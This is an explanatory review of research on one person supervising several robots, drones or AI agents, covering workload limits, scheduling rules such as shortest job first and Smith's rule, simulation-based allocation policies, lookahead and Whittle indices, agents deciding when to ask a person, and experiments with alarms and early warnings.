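The last two rows come from research that Porat and colleagues review, and they suggest that autonomy matters a lot for team size. Every decision takes some of the supervisor's time if the system must wait for approval, but the supervisor can let most decisions pass if it acts unless someone objects. Larger teams are possible partly because the supervisor checks less, so we can infer little from a limit of twelve about how many bad decisions a person would catch.

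Performance also depends on how often agents need help, which is partly up to the supervisor. Nehme and Cummings simulated three drones that each worked alone for an average of 60 seconds and then needed 10 seconds of help. Ignoring waiting and switching time, that keeps the supervisor busy for 30 seconds in every 70, or 43% of the time. Replacing one drone with a boat that can work alone for only 30 seconds raises the figure to 54%, while replacing it with a relay drone that can work alone for 120 seconds lowers it to 36%. A supervisor who checks the three original drones every 30 seconds, twice as often as they need, is busy 75% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. Checking too often can therefore push a supervisor past that point, even with a team that is easy to manage.

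In Nehme and Cummings's simulation, performance fell sharply as the supervisor got busier, with a correlation of −0.90. This is weak evidence about real supervisors, because the researchers built in the assumption that very busy supervisors lose situation awareness and take longer to notice problems.

Agents that depend on one another can be easier or harder to supervise than independent ones. Porat and colleagues linked two drones so that one positioned itself by the other and the operator only had to direct one camera at a time. Operators kept a moving target locked in view 42% of the time with the linked pair and 31% with a single drone. Robots that have to meet at the right moment demand more of the supervisor. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 11 people each supervised three robots chasing three opponents, and two robots had to be close to an opponent to tag it. Making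 each robot better at finding opponents did not necessarily make the team better at tagging them, because the supervisor also had to bring two robots together.

The supervisor is not always what limits a team's performance. Porat and colleagues cite a simulation of drones over a city in which the first two drones made the most difference and any beyond the fourth added almost nothing. An organisation in that position has little reason to look for a supervisor who can handle eight drones.

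### Poor allocation or too little time

A team may do badly because its supervisor attends to the wrong things or because there is more work than one person can do, and these two problems need different remedies.

In the fan-out example with 15 seconds of help per robot, five robots use all of the supervisor's time. Eight would need 160% of it, so even with perfect timing the supervisor would lose the output of three robots for lack of time. If a real supervisor gets the output of four robots from the team, the difference between four and five is due to poor allocation, provided that each interaction is as short as it can be. Perfect suggestions could raise the output from four robots' worth to five, but not to eight, because choosing a different robot does not shorten the 15 seconds of help. Going beyond five requires quicker interactions, robots that work alone for longer, or another supervisor.

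How performance changes with team size can suggest whether the supervisor lacks time or allocates it poorly. When unused agents can wait without harm, lack of time should make performance level off as the team grows, not fall, because the supervisor can ignore the extra agents. A fall, as in RESCU, suggests poor allocation. This reasoning doesn't apply to drones that are already in the air and will crash or run out of fuel if nobody attends to them. Each extra drone then requires some of the supervisor's time, so performance can fall even if every choice is right.

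Crandall and colleagues tried to estimate how much a better allocation of attention would improve the score. They built a computer model from the first experiment's eight-robot missions and changed only the rule for choosing which robot to serve. The model predicted more than one extra token per mission and less than half the losses, which together would raise the score by nearly three points, a large gain for a mission with at most 22 tokens. But the prediction assumed that interactions would take as long as before. When twelve new participants let the computer choose by this rule, interactions took longer and the score was no better than when they chose for themselves. The predicted gain is best read as what better allocation might add if nothing else changed, and no aid has achieved it.

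In the same experiment, a computer upgrade accidentally made the mouse wheel more sensitive, and participants found cities on the map in 15 seconds instead of 20. Crandall and colleagues report that this raised performance substantially. Saving five seconds on each search gives the supervisor more time for other robots, regardless of the order in which the supervisor attends to them.

In Cummings and Mitchell's four-drone experiment, most of the waiting was caused by problems the participants hadn't noticed. These problems are a good target for an aid, because the participants were doing nothing else at the time. Counting all the waits, noticed or not, reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, although these limits were calculated rather than measured.

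Supervisors can change how much work there is, so the line between the two problems is not fixed. In another experiment by Goodrich and colleagues, 23 people guided teams of three robots to goals that appeared at random. Some of the robots needed frequent steering, and in the most complicated mazes there was not enough time to serve them one after another. The researchers had predicted that teams with two or three such robots would be slow, but people did better than predicted. They spread the robots across the maze, guided whichever one was near a goal, and ignored goals far from any robot, instead of trying to take every robot to a goal.

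These participants had no more time than the prediction assumed, but they found a plan that took less time. An aid that only picks the next robot could easily miss such a plan. Similarly, the most useful advice for many participants in RESCU would have been to leave two robots outside, which a ranking of the robots already in the building could not tell them.

### Sharing the agents among several supervisors

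A second supervisor increases the total time available for supervising the agents, which better suggestions cannot do. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo measured how much a second supervisor helped. Forty-eight novices used robots to search simulated buildings for explosives, 16 of them alone and 32 in pairs. Partners saw the same map, could command any robot and communicated through a chat window.

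People supervising six bomb-detecting robots alone found an average of 5 bombs in 20 minutes, and pairs found about 7. In a harder version that added eight mine-clearing robots, people working alone cleared 28 mines and pairs cleared about 30. In both versions, pairs achieved much less than twice the output of one person. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the task limited what pairs could add. There were only five buildings to search, and most of the mines lay near the entrances, so the remaining ones were scattered and hard to find.

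The extra time helped the supervisors. In the harder version, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than someone working alone, reported 27% less time pressure, and controlled over a third fewer robots. A score based only on bombs and mines would leave out most of this benefit.

Pairs often split the work by type of robot, and those that specialised more in mine clearing found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. The driver of a fence-patrol vehicle also did much better when someone else watched the cameras, which suggests that dividing the work by role can help. The mine-clearing correlation may not reflect a benefit of specialising, however, because the pairs chose their own roles and the specialisation score was the difference between the numbers of mine-clearing robots that the two partners controlled. Running many of these robots could both raise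 a pair's score and help it find more mines.

Working together also takes time. When Porat and colleagues had three operators watch a building with three drones, the team missed 1% of the vehicles going in or out, while a single operator with extra tools missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission instead of 3.5. With two drones, the team and the single operator missed about the same number of vehicles. With four, single operators felt lost and some ignored a drone, while the team spent much of its time talking. Porat and colleagues conclude that one person has the advantage when the camera views overlap, and a team has it when the views are unrelated.

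Supervisors with time to spare can help a robot before its performance drops to the minimum. In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, results were best when a supervisor used only half of the available capacity. Two supervisors with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. The 50% figure depends on the assumption that early attention keeps improving a robot's performance up to a ceiling, and would not apply to a robot that was already doing its job perfectly well.

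## Calculating where attention should go

A second supervisor adds capacity but is expensive. *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2006) put NASA's salary bill for monitoring two Mars rovers at more than $40 million a year. If there is no money for more supervisors, a computer can help the existing one use their time better by working out which agent they should serve next.

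The calculation starts from the current situation, including which agents have stopped and how much time is left. It also needs estimates of how long each kind of help takes and what it achieves. Someone has to set an objective, such as the least total downtime or the most orders packed. The computer then compares the available choices and returns either the next agent to serve or an allocation policy, which covers situations that have not happened yet. Whether the system recommends the result or imposes it is a separate decision.

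### The supervisor as a queue

In the simplest method, the supervisor is like a cashier, and the agents that need help are like customers in a queue. Suppose three robots stop at almost the same time while the supervisor is finishing another task. In the order they stopped, they need repairs of 60, 20 and 10 seconds.

| Policy | Repairs finished after | Mean completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 60, 80 and 90 s | 76.7 s |
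| Shortest job first | 10, 30 and 90 s | 43.3 s |

The supervisor works for 90 seconds either way. The mean changes because all three robots wait for the first repair, two wait for the second and only one waits for the third:

sum of completion times = 3 × first repair + 2 × second repair + third repair

This gives 230 seconds in order of arrival and 130 with the shortest repair first. If a longer repair comes just before a shorter one, swapping them lowers the sum by the difference between their lengths. When no such pair is left, the repairs run from shortest to longest and the sum is as low as it can be.

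Shortest job first treats every robot's downtime as equally bad. If some delays cost more than others, the supervisor should divide the cost of delay by the repair time and start with the highest result. This is Smith's rule, from 1956:

priority = cost of each second of delay / repair time

Suppose the robot that needs a 60-second repair is blocking a corridor, so each second of delay loses 12 points, compared with 1 point for each of the others. Its priority is 12/60 = 0.2, against 0.1 for the robot with the 10-second repair and 0.05 for the one with the 20-second repair. Repairing them in that order loses 880 points in total, whereas doing the shortest repair first and the longest last loses 1,120. If the corridor robot's delay lost fewer than 6 points a second, the 10-second repair should go first.

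Smith's rule assumes that every second of delay does the same harm, so it can't represent a drone that can wait 100 seconds without harm but then runs out of battery. It also depends on good estimates of repair times. Suppose the 10-second repair turns out to take 100 seconds. Shortest job first still puts it at the front, and the mean completion time rises to 133 seconds, compared with 107 seconds if the jobs were done in order of arrival. A supervisor who notices the mistake early can put the job aside, but a policy that uses only the original estimate cannot suggest this.

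Repairs also keep arriving. If a new 20-second job appears every 20 seconds, a supervisor who always takes the shortest job first never gets to the 60-second one. Taking jobs in order of arrival makes the average downtime longer, but Mau and Dolan point out that it minimizes the longest downtime. That may matter more than the average to a supervisor who must not leave any robot stranded.

A new arrival raises the question of whether to interrupt the current repair. In an example from Mau and Dolan, with minutes as the unit, the supervisor is two minutes into a ten-minute repair when another robot needs seven minutes of help. Switching at once would save the new robot the remaining eight minutes of waiting. The first robot would lose nine minutes: seven for the other repair, and two because its own repair would have to start again. The supervisor should therefore carry on. In general, switching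 pays only if:

current repair time > new repair time + 2 × time already spent

This result depends on the assumption about lost work, which fits a job like taking a soil sample that a robot may have to restart. If the supervisor could resume the repair where it stopped, the first robot would lose only seven minutes, and switching would be the better choice.

In Mau and Dolan's simulations, their rule reduced downtime compared with existing rules. It also let one supervisor handle more robots than the fan-out formula predicts, especially when repair times varied widely. These gains assume that the robots can estimate their own repair times accurately and that the supervisor follows the list. By contrast, *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) reports a test with people in which shortest job first matched the best alternative on most measures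 but did not beat it.

None of these rules matters much if requests seldom overlap. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load from ten robots that are learning to handle objects, using measurements from one robot:

share of the supervisor's time = number of robots × help time / independent working time

A robot doing a test-tube task needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds, so ten such robots would take up 31% of the supervisor's time. Ten robots doing the easiest of the four tasks would take up 8.5%. Several robots could still need help at once. If requests came at random, about one in four from the test-tube robots would arrive while the supervisor was busy, compared with fewer than one in ten for the easiest task. So few requests would overlap that even answering them in the best possible order would save little time.

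### Replaying a mission with different choices

A queue rule takes the list of repairs as given, but in a real mission the supervisor's choices also affect what needs doing later. The RESCU participants, for example, sent in robots that they then had to rescue. To capture such effects, Crandall and colleagues simulated the whole mission with a four-part model.

The interaction part describes how a robot's state changes while the supervisor works with it, and how long this takes. The neglect part describes what the robot does afterwards if nobody is attending to it. The other two parts are the switching time and the allocation policy. Each part is a set of probabilities, because the same robot in the same state may need five seconds of help on one occasion and fifteen on another.

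Crandall and Cummings explain how to build these parts from a log that records, at every moment, each robot's state and which robot the supervisor is serving. They divided the robots' situations into 22 states, such as exploring without a token or waiting for help with a pickup. Every interaction in the log provides one sample of each part. The simulation then pieces together new missions from these samples:

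1. It draws a switching time and lets all the robots carry on for that long.
2. It chooses a robot according to the allocation policy.
3. It draws a recorded interaction with a robot in the same state at a similar point in the mission. The other robots carry on meanwhile.
4. It draws a recorded period of neglect for the robot just served and returns to the first step.

The log records what a neglected robot does only until the supervisor comes back to it. Crandall and Cummings suggest estimating what it would have done if neglected for longer from other robots that passed through the same states.

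They ran the simulation 5,000 times for each team size. The average number of objects collected was nearly identical to the participants' average. With six and eight robots, the simulation slightly overestimated losses, probably because larger teams can be in far more combinations of states than the log covers. This fit shows that the model can reproduce the missions it was built from, but predicting results under another allocation policy is a harder test.

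To find a better policy for eight robots, Crandall and colleagues changed only the fourth part. They simplified the problem by dividing the mission into eight one-minute periods and the robots' situations into five states. A policy ranks the five states separately for each minute. Robots making good progress always come last, which leaves 24 possible orders for the other four states in each minute and 24⁸, or about 110 billion, possible policies for the whole mission.

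The researchers could not simulate every possible policy, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It scored 35 policies at a time by simulation, kept the best two, and replaced the rest with altered or combined versions of policies that had scored well. This method usually finds a good policy, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

The policy it found gave low priority to sending robots into the building in the last three minutes, as participants had mistakenly done. From the second minute to the fifth, it put less weight on correcting routes and more on jobs that robots could not do alone, such as picking up tokens. It also gave high priority to correcting routes in the first minute, but the researchers could see no clear reason for this. The model predicted a gain of nearly three points from this policy.

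Crandall and colleagues then checked how much the policy depended on their simplifications. Dividing the mission into more than eight periods brought no substantial improvement. The same policy remained the best when they halved or doubled the switching time, and when they changed the value of a token relative to a robot. It did not remain the best after large changes in the time needed to find a city on the map, so supervisors who are much faster or slower than average at this task should follow different policies.

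A ranking of states also leaves out how many robots are in each. The ranking is the same whether one robot is stuck and seven are waiting for a goal, or seven are stuck and one is waiting. If the supervisor departs from the policy in one minute, the best order for the next minute may change. In the model, though, the original policy still did well after a departure similar to those people normally made.

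All these checks took place inside the simulation. They suggest that the policy was a sensible solution to the problem as modelled, but they can't show how people would work under it.

### Looking a few steps ahead

The RESCU policy was complete before the mission began. In *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration*, Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues (2017) instead had a program work out the next piece of advice during the task, based on the current situation. In one task, ten robots brought goods to packing stations in a simulated warehouse, while one person packed the orders and dealt with problems such as products that had fallen in a robot's path.

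The program considers each action the supervisor could take now, followed by the best next action, and so on for k actions. With s for the current situation, t for the time and a for the action, the value of an action is:

V(a, s, t, k) = Σ P(s′) × [reward during a + max V(a′, s′, t + C, k − 1)]

The sum covers every situation s′ that the action could lead to, and P(s′) is the probability of each. C is the time the action takes, during which the team keeps earning rewards. "Max" means choosing the best next action a′ once the first is complete. When no steps are left, the program adds the expected reward if nobody intervenes again before the task ends. It then recommends the action with the highest total. A discount factor can make later rewards count for less, but the warehouse version valued all orders packed within the session equally.

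Here is an example with invented numbers. Five minutes remain, and the team is packing two orders a minute. Clearing an aisle would take one minute and raise the rate to 2.5. Moving a stuck robot would take half a minute and raise the rate only to 2.2. But the supervisor could then reopen a packing station in another half minute, which would raise the rate to 3.

When the program looks one step ahead, it calculates an expected 12 orders if the supervisor clears the aisle (2 during the work and 10 afterwards) and 10.9 if the supervisor moves the robot, so it recommends clearing the aisle. When it looks two steps ahead, it calculates that moving the robot and then reopening the station would give 14.1 orders. Clearing the aisle and then moving the robot would give 12.7 if their benefits are additive. It therefore recommends moving the robot first.

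The amount of computation grows quickly as the program looks further ahead. If there are A possible actions at each step, looking k steps ahead means comparing about Aᵏ sequences. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted 520 possible actions in the warehouse, which makes about 270,000 sequences of two actions, 141 million of three and 73 billion of four. The program skips actions that are impossible at the time, such as packing an order whose goods have not arrived. Even so, it needed a specially written version to look three steps ahead within a second, and looking four steps ahead took too long to be useful.

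Whether looking further ahead is worthwhile depends on the task. In the warehouse, looking one step ahead gave the same advice as looking two steps ahead about 80% of the time. In a simulated search for objects with ten robots, the two gave the same advice more than 95% of the time, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used only one step there.

The program also needs a value for each situation. To estimate this for the warehouse, the researchers ran 150 hours of simulation with no supervisor and measured how many orders the robots filled per minute. They tried more than 100 formulas and kept the one that fitted best. In this formula, obstacles reduce the share of active orders that the robots can fill. The loss from inactive robots grows with the square of their number, so three inactive robots cause nine times as much loss as one.

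The simulations for the search task measured the time to the next object using robots that never malfunctioned. This avoided recruiting supervisors for hundreds of hours, but the advice was for robots that did break down. If the formula undervalues a situation that is common in practice, every calculation that includes that situation will be too low, and looking further ahead will not fix this. The warehouse program also assumes that every feasible action succeeds, so it could repeatedly recommend a repair that keeps failing. Even so, people packed more orders with the program's advice than without it.

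When the timings are predictable enough, a computer can plan all the supervisor's help in advance. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (2022) treats the whole timetable as one optimisation problem. Exact solutions take too long for large teams, so the paper also presents a method that keeps improving a schedule and can stop at any point. The evidence for it so far comes from numerical simulations.

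### Putting a price on help

Lookahead is even slower with several supervisors, because the program has to consider combinations of robots. There are 84 ways to choose three robots out of nine, and each choice can lead to many situations. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by scoring each robot separately and sending the supervisors to the robots with the highest scores.

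The method comes from bandit problems, in which a gambler must decide which of many slot machines to play. In a *restless* bandit problem, the machines change even when nobody is playing them, much as robots may move forward or get stuck while the supervisor is attending to something else.

A robot's score, known as the Whittle index, is based on an imaginary fee for each moment of help. Helping the robot makes sense at a low fee but not at a very high one. The index is the fee at which helping the robot now and leaving it alone are equally good. Three supervisors would go to the three robots with the highest positive indices.

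In a simple case, a stuck robot stays stuck until someone frees it and causes no further costs after that. Its index is then:

index = cost per step × chance of freeing it per step × γ / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later losses count for less. Let γ be 0.9. Robot A loses 4 points for each step it stays stuck, and a supervisor has a 25% chance of freeing it in each step. Its index is 4 × 0.25 × 9 = 9. Robot B loses 2 points per step, but the chance of freeing it is 80%, so its index is 14.4. A single supervisor should help B first, even though A loses points twice as fast.

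This is Smith's rule again. A takes four steps to free on average and B takes 1.25, so the loss from delay per step of work is higher for B. The index becomes more useful in the full model, where robots travel through a series of waypoints and can get stuck again after a repair. It also lets supervisors help robots that are still moving, for instance by steering them through a difficult stretch.

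The index method works only if a robot that stops being worth helping as the imaginary fee rises never becomes worth helping again at a higher fee. Dahiya and colleagues proved that this always holds when a supervisor can drive a robot to its next waypoint equally well whether or not the robot is stuck. When the supervisor can only reset a stuck robot, they proved that it holds if faults are infrequent enough and resets succeed often enough. In one of their examples, a reset must have at least a 14.62% chance of working.

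These conditions are stricter than necessary. In 1,000 randomly generated cases with γ at 0.99, the indices behaved properly in 940, though only 452 met the researchers' conditions. In the remaining 60, an index could be meaningless. A designer should therefore check a system's numbers before using the method.

In simulations with up to four robots and two supervisors, which were small enough for a computer to calculate the best possible policy, the index policy's cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. On larger problems, with up to 25 robots, it did better than looking one or two steps ahead wherever the lookahead programs finished in time. Sending supervisors to randomly chosen stuck robots did worst.

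The difference in speed was far greater. For nine robots and three supervisors, two-step lookahead took 62 seconds per decision and one-step lookahead took 0.64 seconds. The index policy took about two millionths of a second, because it only has to look up scores already calculated. If a tenth robot joins the team, the system calculates scores only for that robot.

Dahiya and colleagues simulated the supervisors as well as the robots. They assumed that every robot's chances of moving on, getting stuck and recovering are known, both with and without help. If the system overestimates how easily a supervisor can free a certain robot, it will keep sending someone to a robot they can't free. The method also treats supervisors as identical and includes no penalty for switching between robots. In practice, small changes in the indices could send people back and forth, making them work out each situation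 again.

The robots must also be independent, apart from competing for help. This rules out teams like the one in which two robots had to reach an opponent together, because helping one robot changed the value of helping the other.

### Agents that can answer their own questions

An agent that stops because it lacks information may be able to find it without help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies AI software agents that can all ask the same person for information. An agent handling a purchase, for example, may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can ask the person, search earlier orders for the answer, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on it. It can also keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

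Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance falls to 21%, and after two to 14%. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

The calculation balances four penalties: for delaying the task, for each search, for interrupting the person with a question, and for the time the person takes to answer. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier, because it can do that work while it waits.

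They also proved that no method that ranks agents one at a time, whether by fixed priorities or separate indices, is always optimal for this problem. For example, suppose the person can answer one question per minute. Agent X loses 5 points for each minute until its task is complete, but it has two minutes of other work left, so its answer can wait until the second minute. Agent Y loses 1 point per minute and can do nothing until it gets an answer. Together they lose 11 points if the person answers Y first and 12 if the person answers X first.

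When agent Z is added in the same position as X, the person should now answer X before Y, although neither X nor Y has changed. If the person answers Y first, X and Z both need the second minute and one of them finishes late, for a total loss of 26 points. Answering X, then Z, then Y loses 23 points.

Wang and colleagues propose calculating the exact cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks. A pair's cost minus the sum of its separate costs is the penalty for sharing the person's attention. In the example, once Y has its answer, X and Z would cost 5 points each alone but 15 together, so the penalty is 5. The program adds up these penalties to estimate the cost of each possible next step.

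In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than with three common rules for deciding when to ask. When no search can succeed and the person has to answer every question, its cost is at most twice the lowest possible. The method also had the lowest average cost in a case study in which real AI agents carried out purchasing tasks.

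To use this method, a designer has to know how likely the records are to contain each answer and how often the person will be available. Wang and colleagues leave for future work the case where these numbers are unknown. An agent that overestimates the chance of finding an answer in its records will search too long and ask too late. The model also assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which is optimistic for someone who switches between unfamiliar tasks every few minutes.

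### The assumption that people work at the same speed

All these calculations assume that telling supervisors where to attend changes the order of their work but not their speed. This assumption lets researchers use measurements from one way of working to predict performance under another. It was wrong in RESCU, where interactions took about 1.6 seconds longer when the computer picked the robot.

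Because of this error, the model predicted significantly more tokens than participants collected and less than half the losses they suffered. When Crandall and colleagues put in the interaction times they had measured under the computer's direction, both predictions fell well within the margin of error. The simulation therefore worked once it had the right interaction times, but those could be measured only by running the experiment it was meant to predict.

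If repairs take longer when the system chooses their order, the effect of the slowdown depends on how much time the better order saves. With repairs of 60, 20 and 10 seconds, listed in order of arrival, shortest job first saves the robots a combined 100 seconds. Slowing every repair by the same amount delays the first robot by that amount, the second by twice as much and the third by three times as much, so the combined delay is six times the slowdown per repair. The slowdown would have to reach about 17 seconds per repair to cancel the gain. With repairs of 32, 30 and 28 seconds, the better order saves only 8 seconds, and a slowdown of about 1.3 seconds per repair would cancel it.

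A 1.6-second slowdown like the one in RESCU would therefore make the better order pointless in the second case and hardly matter in the first. This may be one reason why policies that are better on paper don't always help people. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues report experiments in which guiding people to a demonstrably better choice of robot did not improve performance. They suspect that people have difficulty following guidance in the form they receive it.

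Rosenfeld and colleagues came closer to measuring the right speed, because they timed 30 students who were following a program's advice. The program gave advice in order of arrival, and the students earned money for following it as well as for packing orders. They packed fewer than 8 orders on average, while people in the later tests without that program packed more than 20. Times from such an unusual session may not apply to normal work. The researchers also found no way to predict how long a particular person would take, so they used the average for everyone.

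The obvious remedy is to measure people's speed while they follow the new policy and then recalculate the policy using those measurements. This may take several rounds, since each new policy could change their speed again. A simpler precaution is to add a few seconds to every directed interaction in the model and check whether the predicted gain remains.

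## Alarms and displays that show where attention is needed

In RESCU, people spent longer on each robot when the computer had chosen it for them. Alarms and displays should avoid this slowdown because they inform supervisors but leave the choice to them. They also address unnoticed problems, which caused the most waiting in the four-drone experiment.

### How an agent reports its own trouble

An alarm needs a rule for what counts as trouble. In a power plant, engineers can set a limit for each temperature or pressure, and a light comes on when a reading crosses it. *Effects of alarms on control of robot teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011) points out that this is hard to do for a team of robots, because an abnormal state of the whole team is difficult to define. If the robots work largely independently, though, each one can monitor itself and report its own faults.

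A robot can detect that it is stuck by comparing what it should be doing with what its sensors measure. If it is driving towards a wall at half a metre per second, the wall should be two metres closer after four seconds. If the laser scanner still shows the same distance, the robot is probably stuck, even if its wheels are turning. The designer has to decide how long the robot waits before it raises an alarm. A longer wait avoids more alarms for robots that are about to free themselves, but it also leaves robots that need help standing still for longer.

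Some problems never produce a report. A robot that has lost its radio link can't send one, so the control station has to treat a long silence as a fault. A robot that is searching a room for the second time won't send one either, because its sensors detect nothing wrong. The supervisor therefore needs to understand the mission as well as the list of faults. *An Event-based Communication Concept for Human Supervision of Autonomous Robot Teams* (Petersen and von Stryk, 2011) calls the knowledge a supervisor needs "situation overview" and notes that it influences all of the supervisor's decisions.

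### When one fault sets off several requests

Self-reporting works less well when robots depend on one another. Kaminka and Elmaliach explain in *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams* that one stuck robot can quickly lead to several requests for help. Suppose three robots are moving in a triangle and one of the two at the back gets caught on a box. The leader stops because the formation has broken, and the third robot stops because the leader has. If each robot reports that it can't continue, the supervisor receives three requests, even though only one robot is stuck.

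When one stuck robot holds up two others, a panel that lists each robot separately makes this look like three problems. A supervisor who spends 15 seconds on each of the two waiting robots before finding the stuck one delays the whole team by 30 seconds. A scheduling rule that counts three repairs would be just as misleading. Grouping the requests by cause would help, but the system would need a record of which robots depend on which.

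Kaminka and Elmaliach designed a display that shows how well robots are coordinating. They tested it with three of Sony's AIBO robot dogs moving in a triangle. Participants, who could not see the robots directly, steered the leader, and the other two tried to keep a fixed distance and angle to it. The ordinary screen showed a camera feed from each robot, which made it hard to judge whether one was falling behind. The new display plotted the robots as dots by their distance from the leader and their angle to it, so a dot out of place meant that the formation was breaking up.

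On average, followers lost the leader least often when the screen included the dots. In an open space, people did best with the dots and all three cameras. When they had to steer around an obstacle, they did best with the dots and only the leader's camera, possibly because the other feeds distracted them. These results are only suggestive, because they come from eight people and Kaminka and Elmaliach report no significance tests. They also excluded a ninth person, who had about ten times as many failures. In a second task, where two robots pushed a bar across the floor, seven other people also kept the robots level better with the dots than with cameras alone.

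Kaminka and Elmaliach also had the waiting robots help find a missing robot, whereas an alarm would only have alerted the operator that it was missing. They disabled one robot and asked eight people to find it with the other two. Participants steered the two robots in turn in one arrangement, and in the other they steered one while the second searched by itself, starting where the missing robot should have been in the formation. The shared search was faster on average for two of the disabled robot's three locations and slightly slower for the third.

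### Six robots with and without alarms

Chien and colleagues tested alarms on a larger group, using robots that worked independently. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, describes the experiment in more detail. Participants supervised six simulated robots searching an office building for victims. The robots followed preset routes while the participants watched small camera pictures for people. To record a victim, a participant had to select the robot, work out its location and camera direction, and mark the victim's position on a map. Robots got stuck at certain points, and the participant had to steer them to their next waypoint.

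Thirty people from the University of Pittsburgh provided usable results. None had controlled robots before. After 15 minutes of training, each completed three 15-minute sessions, one with each version of the screen. The order of the versions varied.

The version without alarms had only the map and the camera pictures. The second version added a panel that showed each robot in green if it was working and yellow if it was in trouble, with a short description of the problem. The third showed only the oldest fault, then the next one once the participant had fixed it or given up on the robot. All the faults were equally hard to fix, so the order in which participants handled them should not have mattered.

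| Average result | No alarms | All alarms shown | One alarm at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before selecting robots with a fault | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Delay before selecting robots with a victim in view | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |
| Neglect time | 1,629 s | 1,741 s | 1,887 s |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 14.9 s | 17.6 s | 16.0 s |

The first three rows are totals across robots and events, which is why they exceed the 900 seconds of a session.

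With all alarms shown, participants selected faulty robots with 23% less delay than without alarms. They also turned to robots with a victim in view with 16% less delay, although the alarms did not cover victims. This is probably because they no longer had to check the pictures for stuck robots and so had more time to look for victims.

The benefit varied a lot. Participants detected faults a total of 277 seconds sooner with all alarms than with none, but the standard deviation of this difference was 608 seconds. If the differences followed a bell curve, about one person in three was slower with the alarms. The alarms didn't necessarily slow them down, since the same person can easily do better in one 15-minute session than in another for unrelated reasons. Still, a designer shouldn't expect every supervisor to improve by 23%.

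Most of the benefit disappeared when participants saw one alarm at a time. They were as slow to reach victims as without alarms, and they neglected robots for significantly longer. Their fault detection time was between those in the other two conditions and did not clearly differ from either. Because the other alarms were hidden, participants could not see how many robots were in trouble and plan around them. A follow-up experiment with faults of different difficulty also tested shortest job first.

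The three versions did not differ significantly in the number of victims found, the area covered, or workload on the NASA-TLX.

The marking times are less certain because Lewis and colleagues contradict themselves. The times in the table above come from their text, where participants were slowest with all alarms on. Their summary table lists the opposite, and their discussion also describes these participants as faster at marking victims. The abstract of the original report by Chien and colleagues does not resolve the contradiction, because it mentions faster detection of faults and victims but not marking times. The text is probably right, since it gives actual averages, and the mistake may have come from the follow-up experiment, where people did mark victims sooner with all alarms shown. Either way, the evidence for an effect is weak, because the direct comparison between all alarms and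 none was significant but the test across all three versions was not (p = 0.21).

Longer jumps between robots could make marking slower. In a later analysis of the same sessions, Lewis and colleagues measured the distance between each robot that participants selected and the one before. The distances were about 8% longer with all alarms shown than with none. A supervisor who jumps to a distant part of the building recognises fewer landmarks there and may need longer to get oriented. But the distances were about the same with one alarm at a time as with all alarms shown, so they can't explain why showing one at a time worked less well.

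### Warnings before an agent stops

The Pittsburgh alarms appeared once a robot was already in trouble. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) tested warnings that gave people some time to act before a robot stopped. At Aalborg University, 21 people, mostly students, supervised simulated robots that followed winding routes on a map. Every five seconds, a randomly chosen robot began to drift off its route. Six seconds later, it either corrected itself or stopped. Participants could return it to its route by selecting it in a list beside the map and clicking on the route.

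Each participant did four 2.5-minute sessions, with three or six robots and with or without warnings. The warning was an orange symbol that appeared in the list when a robot began to drift. Without it, participants had to spot the drift on the map, though a red symbol still marked robots that had stopped. Each robot earned 10 points per second on its route, 5 per second while drifting and none after stopping.

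With six robots, the warnings shortened the average response to a drifting robot by 2.1 seconds, a large reduction given that the robot may stop after six seconds. The median number of stops per session fell from two to zero. With three robots, participants responded one second sooner, but the number of stops did not change significantly. The warnings helped less in this case because three robots are easier to monitor.

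With six robots, the warnings raised the score by 172 points. Six robots that never left their routes would earn 9,000 points in a session, so the gain was about 2% of the maximum. With three robots, the warnings did not clearly raise the score.

The six-robot sessions were also easier than they sound, because Bahodi and colleagues kept the total rate of drifting the same for both team sizes. Participants with six robots had more places to look but no more robots to rescue. With warnings, the larger team earned about 4,500 points more than the smaller one, which is what three extra robots would earn if they never drifted. A real team of six would usually have about twice as many problems as a team of three. Warnings might help more in that case, because there would be more problems to miss, or less, because the supervisor would not have time to respond to every warning.

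The study also provides evidence of where people looked, though from interviews rather than eye tracking. More than half of the participants said that when they had warnings, they used the map mainly to send robots back to their routes. One found it "much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Another participant responded to each warning immediately, lost sight of the other robots, and returned to the list to find that another had gone off its route. Six participants still preferred to rely on the map.

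Bahodi and colleagues worry that warnings encourage people to fixate on the list and lose the overview. The concern is reasonable, but participants in the experiment had little reason to keep the overview, because the list covered every problem that could lose them points. Ignoring the map would be more dangerous if something could go wrong without a warning, such as two robots heading for the same narrow passage.

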